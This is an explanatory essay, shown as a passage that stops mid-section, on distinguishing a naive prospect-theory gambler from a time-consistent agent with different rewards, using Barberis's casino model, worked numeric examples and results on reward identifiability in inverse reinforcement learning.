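# Telling a naive prospect-theory gambler from a time-consistent agent with different rewards

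## The two explanations and the data they must fit

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what a person wants from what the person does. This requires a theory of how wants turn into choices, and sometimes two quite different theories explain the same choices equally well. Gambling is a convenient place to study the problem because the choices are simple, the odds are public, and there is a well-developed theory of gamblers who depart from their own plans.

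Suppose a man bets even money on a fair coin at a casino. One evening he wins the first bet and goes home. Another evening he loses the first bet and stays for a second. He may have planned to quit after a loss and continue after a win, but changed his mind because the first toss changed how he saw the remaining bets. Or he may have done what he wanted both times, because a small win meant a good deal to him and, once behind, he cared more about getting back to even than about falling further behind.

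Evidence supports the first explanation. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues used brokerage data and a series of experiments to compare people's initial plans for taking risk with their later decisions. People planned to stop after losses and continue after gains, but then cut their gains early and chased their losses. The researchers could make this comparison because they knew the plans. An observer who has only the list of bets taken and refused cannot, and so cannot rule out the second explanation.

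Gambler N, the man in the first story, is naive, in a sense defined below, and overweights small probabilities. Gambler C, the man in the second, is time-consistent and weighs outcomes by their probabilities. The question is when some choice of rewards would make C leave the same record as N, and what further data or assumptions would then tell them apart.

### The stopping problem and expected utility

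A stopping problem is a sequence of bets in which the only choice at each point is to play on or leave with the current winnings. In *A Model of Casino Gambling* (Barberis, 2009), the casino offers a 50:50 bet to win or lose a fixed sum h, for up to T rounds. Refusing once ends the game. The possibilities form a tree in which a win moves the gambler one step up and a loss moves him one step down, so after t rounds there are t + 1 positions he could be in. With five rounds, there are 15 positions at which he might have to decide. A plan assigns "play" or "leave" to each of them.

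The model here assumes fair bets, although real casinos keep an edge. *Optimal exit strategies of CPT gamblers in unfair gambles* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) solves the unfair version. Its prospect-theory gamblers may still enter, but they accept smaller losses and stay away once the odds are bad enough. Barberis's plans also depend only on current winnings, whereas Hu and Zhou let the gambler remember the path he took and toss a coin to decide whether to leave. Either can make a plan more attractive to someone who weights probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser who cares only about final winnings gains nothing from memory or coin tosses, so the restriction does not make gambler C worse off.

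Gambler C attaches a number u(x) to leaving with winnings x, and he ranks plans by the average of that number, using the true probabilities. When u depends only on the money he holds on leaving, and is the same in every casino, it is a final-winnings utility. He finds his best plan by backward induction, starting from the last round and working towards the first. Write V(t, x) for the best he can expect after t rounds with winnings x. Then

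V(T, x) = u(x)

V(t, x) = max { u(x), ½ V(t+1, x+h) + ½ V(t+1, x−h) } for t < T.

He plays wherever the second term in the braces is the larger.

An agent is time-consistent if he does what he planned when he reaches a later situation. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, formalize this for stopping problems: the best stopping time worked out at the start must agree with the best one worked out afresh at any later date, provided the agent would not already have stopped under the first. Expected utility passes this test because of the tower rule. A plan's expected utility today is the average of its expected utilities from the positions the gambler might occupy tomorrow. Improving the plan at one position therefore improves the whole plan by the same amount times the chance of getting there. Since that chance is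 never negative, a change that is better at a later position cannot make the original plan worse, so C has no reason to revise.

Time consistency alone does not explain why C enters the casino. If u is concave, meaning that each extra dollar matters less than the last, he never strictly prefers a fair bet to leaving. So either u must curve upwards somewhere, or his reward must include something besides money. Barberis traces the first idea to Friedman and Savage in 1948, and notes a separate line of work in which people enjoy gambling.

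### Cumulative prospect theory

Gambler N evaluates risks by cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed from their 1979 theory in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Cumulative prospect theory differs from expected utility in two ways.

The first is the value function. The gambler measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, which Barberis fixes at the money the gambler brought in, and values them by

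v(x) = x^α for x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for x < 0,

with α between 0 and 1 and λ above 1. The exponent α sets how quickly sensitivity fades with distance from the reference point. A low α makes the gambler cautious about gains, since the second $10 adds less than the first, and bold about losses, since the second $10 lost hurts less than the first. The coefficient λ is loss aversion: it multiplies the pain of every loss. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what prize would make an even chance of losing $25 acceptable, the median answer was $61.

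The second departure is probability weighting. The gambler passes probabilities through the function

w(P) = P^δ / (P^δ + (1−P)^δ)^(1/δ),

which for δ below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. He applies w to cumulative probabilities, counting inwards from the extremes. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₋ₘ, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₋ₘ, …, pₙ. The decision weight on outcome xᵢ is then

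πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ) if xᵢ is a gain

πᵢ = w(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₋ₘ + … + pᵢ₋₁) if xᵢ is a loss,

and the value of the whole gamble is the sum of πᵢ v(xᵢ). In words, the weight on winning $30 is the weighted chance of winning $30 or more, minus the weighted chance of winning strictly more than $30. The best outcome gets w(pₙ) and the worst gets w(p₋ₘ), so when those outcomes are unlikely they count for more than their probabilities.

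A lower δ means stronger overweighting of the extremes. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects showed this overweighting when they valued a chance of $100. Their median cash value was $14 for a 5% chance and only $78 for a 95% chance. From 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with δ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Barberis uses a single δ for both and takes 0.65 as its typical value.

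Barberis stresses that the gambler knows the true probabilities and that the weights describe a taste for lottery-like payoffs. Asking N and C for the chance of five straight wins therefore wouldn't tell them apart, because both would answer correctly.

If δ = 1, then w(P) = P, so the decision weights are ordinary probabilities and prospect theory reduces to expected utility with v as the utility function. A gambler with a kinked, S-shaped v and δ = 1 is therefore a version of gambler C. Barberis found that one such gambler, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.2, enters with a firm plan to leave early if he is winning and stay if he is losing. So α and λ are compatible with time consistency, and the inconsistency comes from δ.

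### Why weighting makes plans change

A gambler who can bet $10 in each of five rounds and has won the first four can leave with $40 or play the last round and finish with $50 or $30. Barberis points out that the probability of winning all five is 1/32 when the gambler enters, which he overweights, but 1/2 after four wins, which he underweights.

The arithmetic is worth doing. Any route through the tree that includes a loss in the first four rounds ends at $30 or below. Two plans that differ only at this position therefore differ only in how they divide up the best 1/16 of the possible evenings. Seen from entry, planning to play at $40 beats planning to leave when

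w(1/32) / w(1/16) > [v(40) − v(30)] / [v(50) − v(30)].

Seen from the position itself, the comparison has the same right-hand side, but the left-hand side becomes w(1/2). The right-hand side barely moves with α. It is exactly 0.5 when α = 1 and about 0.503 when α = 0.95. The left-hand side moves a great deal:

| δ | w(1/32) | w(1/16) | Ratio at entry, w(1/32)/w(1/16) | Ratio after four wins, w(1/2) |
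|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 0.093 | 0.138 | 0.673 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.168 | 0.779 | 0.354 |

Without probability weighting, the two ratios are equal, so the gambler does what he planned. With δ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, the ratio is well above 0.503 when he enters and well below it when he has to decide whether to play for the fifth win. So he plans to play for it, but when the time comes he takes his $40 and leaves.

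With the same numbers, the gambler reverses his plan in the opposite direction after four straight losses. He must now choose between a certain loss of $40 and an even chance of losing $50 or $30. All the outcomes are losses, so λ cancels, and he prefers to play when the ratio is *below* 0.503. At entry the ratio is 0.779, because he overweights the 1/32 chance of losing $50, so he plans to leave. When he actually faces the choice, the ratio is 0.354, so he plays.

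With λ = 1.5, these values of α and δ describe a gambler who, by Barberis's calculation, would enter a five-round casino. The same reversals occur at the median estimates, although a gambler with those values would not enter a casino this short.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed gamblers

A gambler's response to this depends on whether he foresees it. Huang and colleagues trace the standard division to work by the economist Robert Strotz in the 1950s.

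The naive gambler does not foresee the change. At every position he works out the plan that looks best from there, takes its first step, and makes a new plan at the next position. Barberis notes that naivety can take two forms. The gambler may not realise that he will want to deviate from his plan, or he may expect the temptation and wrongly think he will resist it. Experience should correct the first form sooner than the second.

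A sophisticated gambler knows that his later self will overrule him and treats that self's choices as a constraint. Like C, he works backwards, deciding at each position whether to play given what he will actually do afterwards. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) proves that he never stops later than a naive gambler with the same preferences. Both face the same gamble at each position, but the sophisticated gambler has fewer plans for later play to choose from, so playing on never looks better to him than to the naive gambler.

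The third man, known as "pre-committed" or "resolute", also foresees the temptation to abandon his plan, and he can bind himself to it. He picks the plan that looks best at entry and carries it out, for instance by bringing little cash and leaving his bank card at home. The naive gambler enters with the same plan, and their behavior differs only once the first temptation arrives.

A sophisticated gambler who cannot bind himself is technically time-consistent, because he makes only plans he will follow. But he still weights probabilities and differs from gambler C. Here, "time-consistent agent" means an expected-utility maximiser unless the context shows otherwise.

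### Observational equivalence and kinds of data

In econometrics, two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data (Dufour and Hsiao 2008, in the encyclopedia entry *identification*). A model is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent.

The definition depends on what counts as data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build this in by treating each source of data as a function that takes a reward and returns what the observer would see. Two rewards with the same output are indistinguishable from that source, however much of it the observer collects. The idea carries over to gamblers N and C if the input is a pair: a reward, plus the decision rule that turns the reward into behaviour. Two such pairs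 are then observationally equivalent for a given kind of data if they predict exactly the same data of that kind. For a gambler, five kinds matter:

- Play in one casino: whether he plays or leaves at each position he reaches, with the odds, the stake and the number of rounds fixed. Many evenings may be needed to see every branch, and positions beyond a point where he always leaves stay out of sight.
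- Play in several casinos: the same record when the odds, stakes or number of rounds vary.
- Stated plans: what he intends, at entry, for each later position.
- Binding choices: whether he accepts an arrangement that holds him to a plan, and whether he will enter only if he can have one.
- Prices: how much money he would give up, at entry or later, to follow one course and not another.

Plans and play are separate kinds of data because inferring one from the other takes a theory. C's plan at entry gives his play at every position he reaches, while N's gives only the first move. It is also not obvious in advance how much a record of plans will settle. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) argue in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that designs that compare earlier choices with later revisions need stronger assumptions than researchers had perhaps appreciated, and that prices can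 reveal what revisions alone leave open.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. Either N or C can therefore be used to predict future play in the same casino, but their predictions may differ if the casino changes its odds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that rewards which imply identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour in another, even under the same decision rule.

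### Why the decision rule matters for inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a system that used it to learn travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that any such method needs a decision rule, called a behavioural model, and looks for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under that rule. A wrong reward that reproduces the behaviour may be good enough for imitating a person, but using the wrong rule can give a badly wrong answer about what the person wants.

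Their example is about time, not risk, but the structure is the same. A man can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). He discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, the full course is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he buys the membership. Once he has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home. If going home is worth nothing, an observer who assumes he is time-consistent must conclude that he doesn't mind buying memberships and may enjoy it. An observer who assumes he is naive can correctly infer that he dislikes paying and hoped to exercise.

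The same thing happens when the first observer watches gambler N. The observer will infer a reward that makes staying after a loss worthwhile, and a program built to serve that reward might offer to lend him money when he runs out of cash. On arriving, N would have asked for the opposite. Skalse and Abate name prospect theory as an interesting extension of their work. The observer also cannot infer the decision rule from the same record alone, because theorems show that behaviour does not by itself determine both the rule and the reward.

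## Working out what the naive gambler plans and what he does

A naive gambler makes a new plan at every position, so predicting his evening takes a separate calculation for each position he might reach. Barberis does it like this:

1. List every plan open to the gambler from where he stands, including leaving at once.
2. For each plan, work out the chance of each amount he could finish with. Count the amounts from the money he brought in, and the chances from the present position.
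3. Turn those chances into decision weights and compute the plan's prospect-theory value.
4. Pick the plan with the highest value. If it is worth strictly more than leaving now, he plays one round. Otherwise he leaves.
5. If he played, move to the new position, discard the plan and start again.

The calculation at the entrance gives his plan. Joining up the first moves from all the calculations gives his play.

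Backward induction can't be relied on to find the plan, because it keeps only the continuation that looks best from each position, and the plan gambler N likes best at the entrance may need a continuation that has already been discarded. Each plan therefore has to be valued as a whole, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Five rounds have 15 positions and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways of marking them "play" or "leave", although many of these amount to the same plan. Eight rounds have about 69 billion ways. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* repeated the search on a desktop computer, taking 39 seconds for five rounds and 27 hours for seven, and estimated that eight would take 300 days.

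Step 2 tacitly assumes that the gambler weights probabilities as they stand now. Barberis mentions the economist Mark Machina's view that a gambler who re-plans in this way is wrongly ignoring risks he has already borne. If he kept judging plans as if he were still at the entrance, counting branches of the tree he can no longer reach, he would carry out his original plan.

### Gambler N in a two-round casino

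The smallest casino in which a gambler's actions can differ from his plan offers two rounds of fair $1 bets. Gambler N has α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.2. He values a gain of $1 at 1 and a gain of $2 at 2^0.95 = 1.932, and he values losses of $1 and $2 at −1.2 and −2.318. He weights a 1/4 chance at 0.268 and a 1/2 chance at 0.354.

There are three positions (the entrance, $1 up and $1 down) and five plans that really differ:

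| Plan | Final winnings | Value at entry |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | $0 | 0 |
| Play one round, then leave | +$1 (1/2), −$1 (1/2) | −0.071 |
| Play both rounds | +$2 (1/4), $0 (1/2), −$2 (1/4) | −0.104 |
| Leave after a win, play on after a loss | +$1 (1/2), $0 (1/4), −$2 (1/4) | −0.268 |
| Leave after a loss, play on after a win | +$2 (1/4), $0 (1/4), −$1 (1/2) | +0.093 |

Only the last plan, whose value is w(1/4)·v(2) − 1.2·w(1/2), beats staying out. He therefore enters, intending to go home if he loses and to play again if he wins.

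If he wins, he can leave with $1, which is worth 1 to him, or play for an even chance of $2 or nothing, which is worth 0.354 × 1.932 = 0.683, so he leaves. If he loses, leaving is worth −1.2. Playing gives him an even chance of ending up down $2 or back at zero, which is worth −1.2 × 0.683 = −0.820, so he plays.

He has therefore done the reverse of what he planned. His actions match the plan in the fourth row, which he valued at −0.268 at the entrance and ranked last of the five. He never chose that plan as a whole, because he made a different calculation at each step.

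N enters mostly because he underweights the even chance of losing $1. He barely overweights the chance of winning, because in a casino this small even the least likely win has a probability of 0.25, which he weights at 0.268. With true probabilities the plan would be worth −0.117. Changing only the weight on the win raises that to −0.082, which is still not enough for him to enter, while changing only the weight on the loss raises it to +0.059. Overweighting an unlikely jackpot better explains why a gambler enters a longer casino.

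### Which gamblers reverse their plans

Barberis solves the two-round case for all values of α and δ between 0 and 1 and all λ above 1. The answer depends on a single constant,

K = 2^α · w(1/4) / w(1/2).

The plan to leave after a loss and play on after a win has a positive value when 2^α · w(1/4) > λ · w(1/2), which is the same as K > λ. Its mirror image, leaving after a win and playing on after a loss, has a positive value when K < 1/λ. Playing exactly one round, or both rounds whatever happens, never has a positive value, because the gains and losses are symmetric and the losses hurt more. This leaves three cases:

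- If K > λ, the gambler enters planning to leave after a loss and play on after a win, and then does the opposite.
- If K lies between 1/λ and λ, he stays out.
- If K < 1/λ, he enters planning to leave after a win and play on after a loss, and does just that.

For gambler N, K is 1.464, above his λ of 1.2. With λ = 1.5 he would stay out, as would a gambler with Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, for whom K is about 1.23 and λ is 2.25. Barberis concedes that naive gamblers enter the two-round casino only for a very narrow range of parameters, so the example is weak evidence that prospect theory explains casino gambling. It is still useful for comparing explanations, because readers can check every number by hand.

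Once the gambler is inside, K and λ no longer affect his choices. After a win he compares 1 with 2^α · w(1/2). Since 2^α is below 2 and w(1/2) is below 1/2, the product is below 1, so he leaves. After a loss he makes the same comparison with the signs reversed and λ multiplying both sides, so he plays. Every prospect-theory gambler of this kind who enters the casino therefore plays the same way.

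A second gambler has α = 0.5, δ = 0.95 and λ = 1.2. His K is 0.737, below 1/λ = 0.833, so he enters planning to leave after a win and play on after a loss, a plan he values at +0.058. He keeps to this plan, and his record is identical to N's, so an observer can't tell from the record that N changed his mind on every branch while the second gambler never did. The two also gamble for different reasons. N came for the chance of winning $2, while the second gambler likes the even chance of a small win and isn't much bothered by the prospect of a larger loss.

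### Five rounds

More rounds give the gambler more ways to build a lopsided gamble out of even bets. Barberis's main example has five rounds and a gambler with α = 0.95, δ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, who is like gambler N but somewhat more loss averse. This gambler's best plan at entry is to leave if he loses the first round, leave if his winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise play to the end. With $1 bets, he values this plan at 0.337.

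The table sets out this plan beside his actual play, worked out position by position:

| Final winnings | Chance under the plan | Decision weight at entry | Chance under his actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| +$5 | 1/32 | 0.131 | 0 |
| +$3 | 3/32 | 0.082 | 4/32 |
| +$1 | 2/32 | 0.030 | 12/32 |
| $0 | 10/32 | no effect | 6/32 |
| −$1 | 16/32 | 0.354 | 4/32 |
| −$3 | 0 | none | 5/32 |
| −$5 | 0 | none | 1/32 |

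The remote jackpot does matter here, because the gambler weights the 1-in-32 chance of winning $5 at more than four times its true probability. That prize accounts for about 70% of the value he sees in the plan's gains. His losses seem small to him because the plan caps them at $1.

In practice he stops early when he is winning but plays on whenever he is behind. He continues after one win or two, but leaves if he has won three in a row, is $1 up after three rounds, or is level after four. He never reaches the reversal after four straight wins, used earlier to show why plans change, because he leaves with $3 after the third. He planned to play about 2.2 rounds on average and actually plays about 3.8. Evaluated at the entrance, his actual play is worth −0.710.

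The extra rounds cost the gambler nothing on average when the bets are fair, but they cost him money in a real casino. In Barberis's model of a market where casinos and lotteries compete for customers, a casino offers this gambler $10 bets with a 46.5% chance of winning. He expects to lose $1.43 on average over the evening but actually loses $2.57 on average. The casino needs this extra loss to stay in business because it loses money on customers who stick to their plans.

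To see how typical the example is, Barberis took 20 equally spaced values of each parameter (α from 0 to 1, δ from 0.3 to 1, λ from 1 to 4) and solved the five-round casino for all 8,000 combinations. The naive gambler enters the casino in 1,813 of them. In 1,021 of those, he plans to stay longer when winning than when losing, then does roughly the opposite. In the other 792, mostly cases with low α and λ or high δ, he plans to stay longer when losing and mostly does.

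These counts describe a grid of parameter values, not shares of real gamblers. The more useful finding for inferring motives is that, as in the two-round casino, quite different plans lead to nearly the same play. In all 1,813 cases the gambler's actual behaviour matches the example or differs from it at very few positions, and whenever α is above zero he plays to the last round if he is losing.

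To find out whether a longer casino would tempt a gambler with the median estimates, who stays out of this one, Barberis avoids the full search and values just one plan: leave after a first-round loss, leave if winnings later return to zero, otherwise play all T rounds. Under this plan the chance of finishing with at least T + 2 − 2j bets' worth of winnings is C(T−1, j−1)/2^T, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. The plan is therefore worth having if

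Σ (T + 2 − 2j)^α · [w(C(T−1, j−1)/2^T) − w(C(T−1, j−2)/2^T)] > λ · w(1/2),

where j runs from 1 up to the last positive prize and C(T−1, −1) counts as zero. With T = 2 there is only one term and the condition becomes K > λ. Dividing the left side by w(1/2) gives the greatest loss aversion at which this plan still attracts the gambler. At the median α and δ, that limit is 1.23 for two rounds and 1.64 for five. It first passes the median λ of 2.25 at 26 rounds.

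So 26 rounds are enough. A cleverer plan could work in a slightly shorter casino, but *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* finds that even a gambler who may toss coins to help him decide needs at least 25 rounds. The figure depends more on the weighting function than on the plan. The same plan becomes attractive at 20 rounds if we use Tversky and Kahneman's separate estimates of δ for gains and losses instead of Barberis's single value.

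### When he never leaves

The gamblers described so far stop when they are winning. Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, argue that they stop only because the casino offers too limited a choice of bets, and that a naive prospect-theory gambler with enough choice never stops.

Their first theorem has no time in it. It holds that at any level of wealth there is a fair bet with two outcomes that the gambler would accept, and that the bet can be as small as one likes. To see why, offer him a chance p of winning (1 − p)ε against a chance 1 − p of losing pε. The bet is fair for any p. If ε is tiny, his value function is almost straight on each side of his current wealth, although it may be steeper below than above. Let λ be the largest ratio between the two slopes anywhere on the curve. When all the outcomes are gains, he certainly accepts a small enough bet if

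w(p)(1 − p) > λp(1 − w(p)), or equivalently w(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp).

When all the outcomes are losses, the better outcome has the decision weight 1 − w(1 − p), which must exceed the same threshold. Ebert and Strack assume that some p meets both conditions, and show that the two together also cover the case where the gambler has exactly broken even. The assumption holds if the slope of the weighting function exceeds λ near both probability 0 and probability 1. They describe it as probability weighting being stronger than loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function satisfies the assumption for all parameter values. With their estimates and λ = 2.25, the chance of winning can be as high as 7.2%, so the bets needn't be extreme long shots.

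They also assume that the value function has a finite slope on each side of every point and that λ is finite. Gambler N's value function violates the first assumption because the slope of x^0.95 becomes infinite at zero. Ebert and Strack treat power functions like his separately and reach similar results.

We can check N's taste for such bets in the two-round casino. After a win, he turns down an even bet because it is worth 0.683 to him, less than the 1 he gets from leaving. But he stays if the bet is a 10% chance of winning another 90 cents against a 90% chance of losing 10 cents. He gives the 10% chance a weight of 0.198, so this bet is worth 0.198 × 1.9^0.95 + 0.802 × 0.9^0.95 = 1.090, more than leaving.

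In the second theorem, the gambler's winnings move up and down continuously and he can leave at any instant. If his winnings are at x, he can plan to leave when they either fall slightly, to a, or rise by much more, to b. In a fair game the chance of reaching b first is (x − a)/(b − a). By choosing a and b, he can build the kind of bet the first theorem proves exists, so he always has a plan he prefers to leaving immediately. Usually his winnings fall to a. He had planned to leave there, but once there he finds a new pair of thresholds just as attractive, and stays. The same thing happens at every later threshold, so he never leaves.

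The naive gambler keeps playing even when the odds are against him. Ebert and Strack show this by re-measuring money on a scale that makes the unfair game fair. This leaves the ratio of slopes unchanged, so the same argument applies. A gambler whose winnings drift steadily downwards therefore carries on until he is bankrupt. Ebert and Strack take this as a criticism of prospect theory, because probability weighting and naivety together lead to predictions that are too extreme to believe and that expected utility avoids under far weaker restrictions.

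Barberis's gamblers leave because each bet in his casino is symmetric and there are few bets. A gambler facing only even bets has to make his own long shots by planning to stop early on one side and late on the other, which takes several rounds. As the rounds run out, the casino "dries out of skewness", in Ebert and Strack's phrase. In the five-round example, a gambler who is $2 up with three rounds left just about stays, because his best plan is worth 1.950 and leaving is worth 1.932. At $3 up with two rounds left, he leaves, because his best plan is worth 2.728 and leaving is worth 2.840. Both features are needed, since a long run of even bets would let him go on making long shots, and a final bet on a single roulette number would give him one ready-made.

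### What happens with fixed stakes

*When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* proves that with one round left, a naive gambler leaves if he is ahead and plays if he is behind. The proof covers Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and any value function that is concave for gains and convex for losses. When he is ahead, he underweights the chance of winning an even bet, and a win would add less to his happiness than an equal loss would take away. When he is behind, both effects reverse, so he plays.

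The result for losses holds however many rounds remain, because a gambler who is behind can always play one more round and then leave. If he prefers that to leaving when one round remains, he prefers it earlier too, so he never leaves while he is behind. Unlike Ebert and Strack's theorem, this result doesn't require arbitrarily small bets. Consistent with it, in every ten-round case the researchers examined where the gambler enters, he stops while winning and carries on while losing, whether or not he had planned to.

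Removing the deadline brings back the stronger result. He, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, keep the stake at $1 but let the gambler play indefinitely. He can no longer make his long shots small, so he makes them large. Suppose he plans to leave when he is $1 down or $a up. He reaches the upper target with probability 1/(a + 1). For small probabilities w(p) behaves like p^δ, so for large a the value of the prize is roughly

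a^α · (1/a)^δ = a^(α−δ).

The loss can never count for more than λ, so if α is greater than δ, the gambler can make the plan as attractive as he likes by raising his target. There is no best plan, but some plan always beats leaving. The same is true whatever his winnings are later, so he never leaves if he doesn't toss coins to decide.

Gambler N, with α = 0.95 and δ = 0.5, meets this condition, and so do the median estimates. N therefore leaves after one win when the casino offers two rounds, after three straight wins when it offers five, and never when it has no closing time, even though his tastes don't change. An observer who didn't know how long N expected to be able to play could easily mistake these three behaviors for different attitudes to money.

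Other parameter values do produce a best plan, which we can compare directly with what the gambler does, even without a deadline. In one example, He and colleagues use a simpler weighting function, p^0.52, which overweights small chances in much the same way, and set α to 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses, with λ = 2.25. At the entrance, the gambler plans to leave as soon as he is $1 down, which happens 89% of the time under this plan. But he then plays on with certainty at each loss they calculate, from $1 to $5, each time planning to stop if he loses another dollar. Huang and colleagues look at cases outside Ebert and Strack's assumptions and find naive agents who start and later stop at an ordinary threshold, so naivety alone doesn't imply never leaving.

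Some of these results weaken if the gambler can toss a coin as part of his plan. According to *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014), he can then choose to stop in Ebert and Strack's continuous setting. For Barberis's five-round example, *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* finds that coin tossing changes his actual play at only one position, where he is level after two rounds and now leaves with probability 0.179.

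## Building a time-consistent agent who makes the same choices

Once we know where a naive gambler plays and where he leaves, we can look for a mimicking reward, which is a reward function under which a time-consistent agent makes the same choices. If we allow any reward function, one always exists and is easy to write down. The search is harder and more informative when the reward has to resemble something a person might want.

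### A reward for any record of play

Take a casino with T rounds and mark each position according to whether the naive gambler plays or leaves there. Choose a positive number ε smaller than 1/T. Then pay a time-consistent agent as follows:

- 1 − εt for leaving after t rounds, if the naive gambler also leaves at that position or the casino is closing
- 0 for leaving at a position where the naive gambler plays on.

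Working backwards from closing time shows that the agent makes the same choices as the naive gambler. At closing time, he has no choice and collects 1 − εT, which is positive. If he copies the naive gambler from round t + 1 onwards, playing on after t rounds earns him at least 1 − εT and at most 1 − ε(t + 1). If the naive gambler plays at this position, leaving pays nothing, so the agent plays. If the naive gambler leaves, leaving pays 1 − εt, which is more than the agent could get by staying, so he leaves. The same step works for every earlier round, back to the entrance.

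Here is the reward for gambler N's two-round casino, with ε = 0.1:

| Position | What N does | Reward for leaving | Value of playing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Plays | 0 | 0.85 |
| $1 up after one round | Leaves | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| $1 down after one round | Plays | 0 | 0.8 |
| Any winnings after two rounds | Must leave | 0.8 | – |

The argument doesn't depend on the odds, the stakes or prospect theory. It would also work for a man who chose by superstition, as long as he always did the same thing at the same position. If his choices also depended on how he got there, we could attach the rewards to whole histories of wins and losses. So we can never rule out a time-consistent agent from a record of deterministic play in one casino. Armstrong and Mindermann, who study how far we can infer rewards from behaviour, call explanations tailored to the behaviour in this way degenerate.

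The agent must *strictly* prefer each of N's choices. A reward of zero everywhere would make N's play optimal, but it would make all other play optimal too, and so predict nothing. The construction therefore doesn't extend to gamblers who toss coins. The naive gambler who tosses a coin when he is level after two of five rounds has no exact counterpart among expected-utility maximisers. We can make an expected-utility maximiser indifferent at that position, but he would then have no reason to leave exactly as often as the gambler does.

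A reader could easily object that these preferences are absurd. In the table, the agent gets a reward of 0.8 for going home $2 down but nothing for going home $1 down, and he values winning $2 less than winning $1.

We can fix this part of the problem by adding a fixed reward, say 1 unit, for every dollar of winnings. In a fair casino, every plan leaves the gambler's average final winnings equal to his current winnings, so the addition changes the value of leaving and of every way of playing on by the same amount, and his choices stay the same. But the rewards for leaving now rise with money: −1.2 for losing $2, −1 for losing $1, 1.9 for winning $1 and 2.8 for winning $2. The method also works at unfair odds if we instead add a multiple of ((1 − p)/p)^(x/h), where p is the chance of winning each bet. When p is below one half, this also rises with winnings.

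Oddly, the agent's reward still depends on more than how much money he has. Breaking even is worth 0.8 after two rounds but nothing at the entrance.

### A utility for final winnings

A final-winnings utility removes that freedom, because it ignores when the gambler leaves. Call the utility g and set g(0) = 0. A time-consistent agent in the two-round casino, with $1 bets, can make N's choices if

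g(1) ≥ g(2)/2

g(−1) ≤ g(−2)/2

2g(1) + g(−2) ≥ 0.

The top inequality makes him willing to leave after a win, the middle one makes him willing to play after a loss, and the bottom one makes him willing to enter. If he enters, he will finish up $1 half the time, even a quarter of the time and down $2 a quarter of the time, so entering is worth ½g(1) + ¼g(−2). If all three inequalities are strict, he will make only the choices N makes. An agent who values each dollar equally satisfies all three with equality, so he is indifferent between his options.

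Many increasing utilities satisfy the strict versions. If we fix the scale by setting g(1) = 1, then g(2) can be anything between 1 and 2, g(−2) anything between −2 and 0, and g(−1) anything between g(−2) and half of g(−2). For example, winning $1 or $2 could be worth 1 or 1.5, and losing $1 or $2 could be worth −1 or −1.5. A person with these utilities wouldn't be strange, since the second dollar won or lost would matter less to him than the first.

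Gambler C is a member of this group from the same parametric family as N. He has α = 0.5, λ = 1.2 and δ = 1, so he doesn't weight probabilities. After a win, leaving is worth 1 to him and playing on is worth 0.707, so he leaves. After a loss, leaving is worth −1.2 and playing on is worth −0.849, so he plays on. Entering is worth +0.076, so he enters. He makes the same choices as N, but he planned them from the start. At the entrance, N's favourite plan is to leave after a loss and play on after a win, which is the plan C likes least, at −0.246.

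C's attitude to money has to differ from N's for this to work. Without probability weighting, any α below 1 satisfies the two inequalities about leaving and staying, but entering requires

λ < 2^(1−α).

At C's α of 0.5, the limit on loss aversion is 1.414. At N's α of 0.95 it is 1.035, so if N stopped weighting probabilities and kept his other tastes, he would stay at home. At Tversky and Kahneman's median α of 0.88 the limit is 1.087, less than half their median estimate of λ. An observer who assumes time consistency and considers only this family must conclude that the gambler is less sensitive to the size of a win or loss, or much less loss averse, or both, than N is.

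C also enters the five-round casino. He is the gambler without probability weighting whom Barberis found entering it, and backward induction gives entering a value of +0.169.

What about the naive gambler in Barberis's main five-round example, who stops early when he is winning but never when he is behind? A final-winnings utility can reproduce his play as well. With $1 bets, here is one that does:

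| Final winnings ($) | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −25 | −23 | −20 | −16 | −11 | 0 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 32 | 34 |

Some of the choices are close. When he is $1 up after three rounds, leaving is worth 10 and playing on is worth 9.75. When he is $2 up after two rounds, leaving is worth 19 and playing on is worth 19.5.

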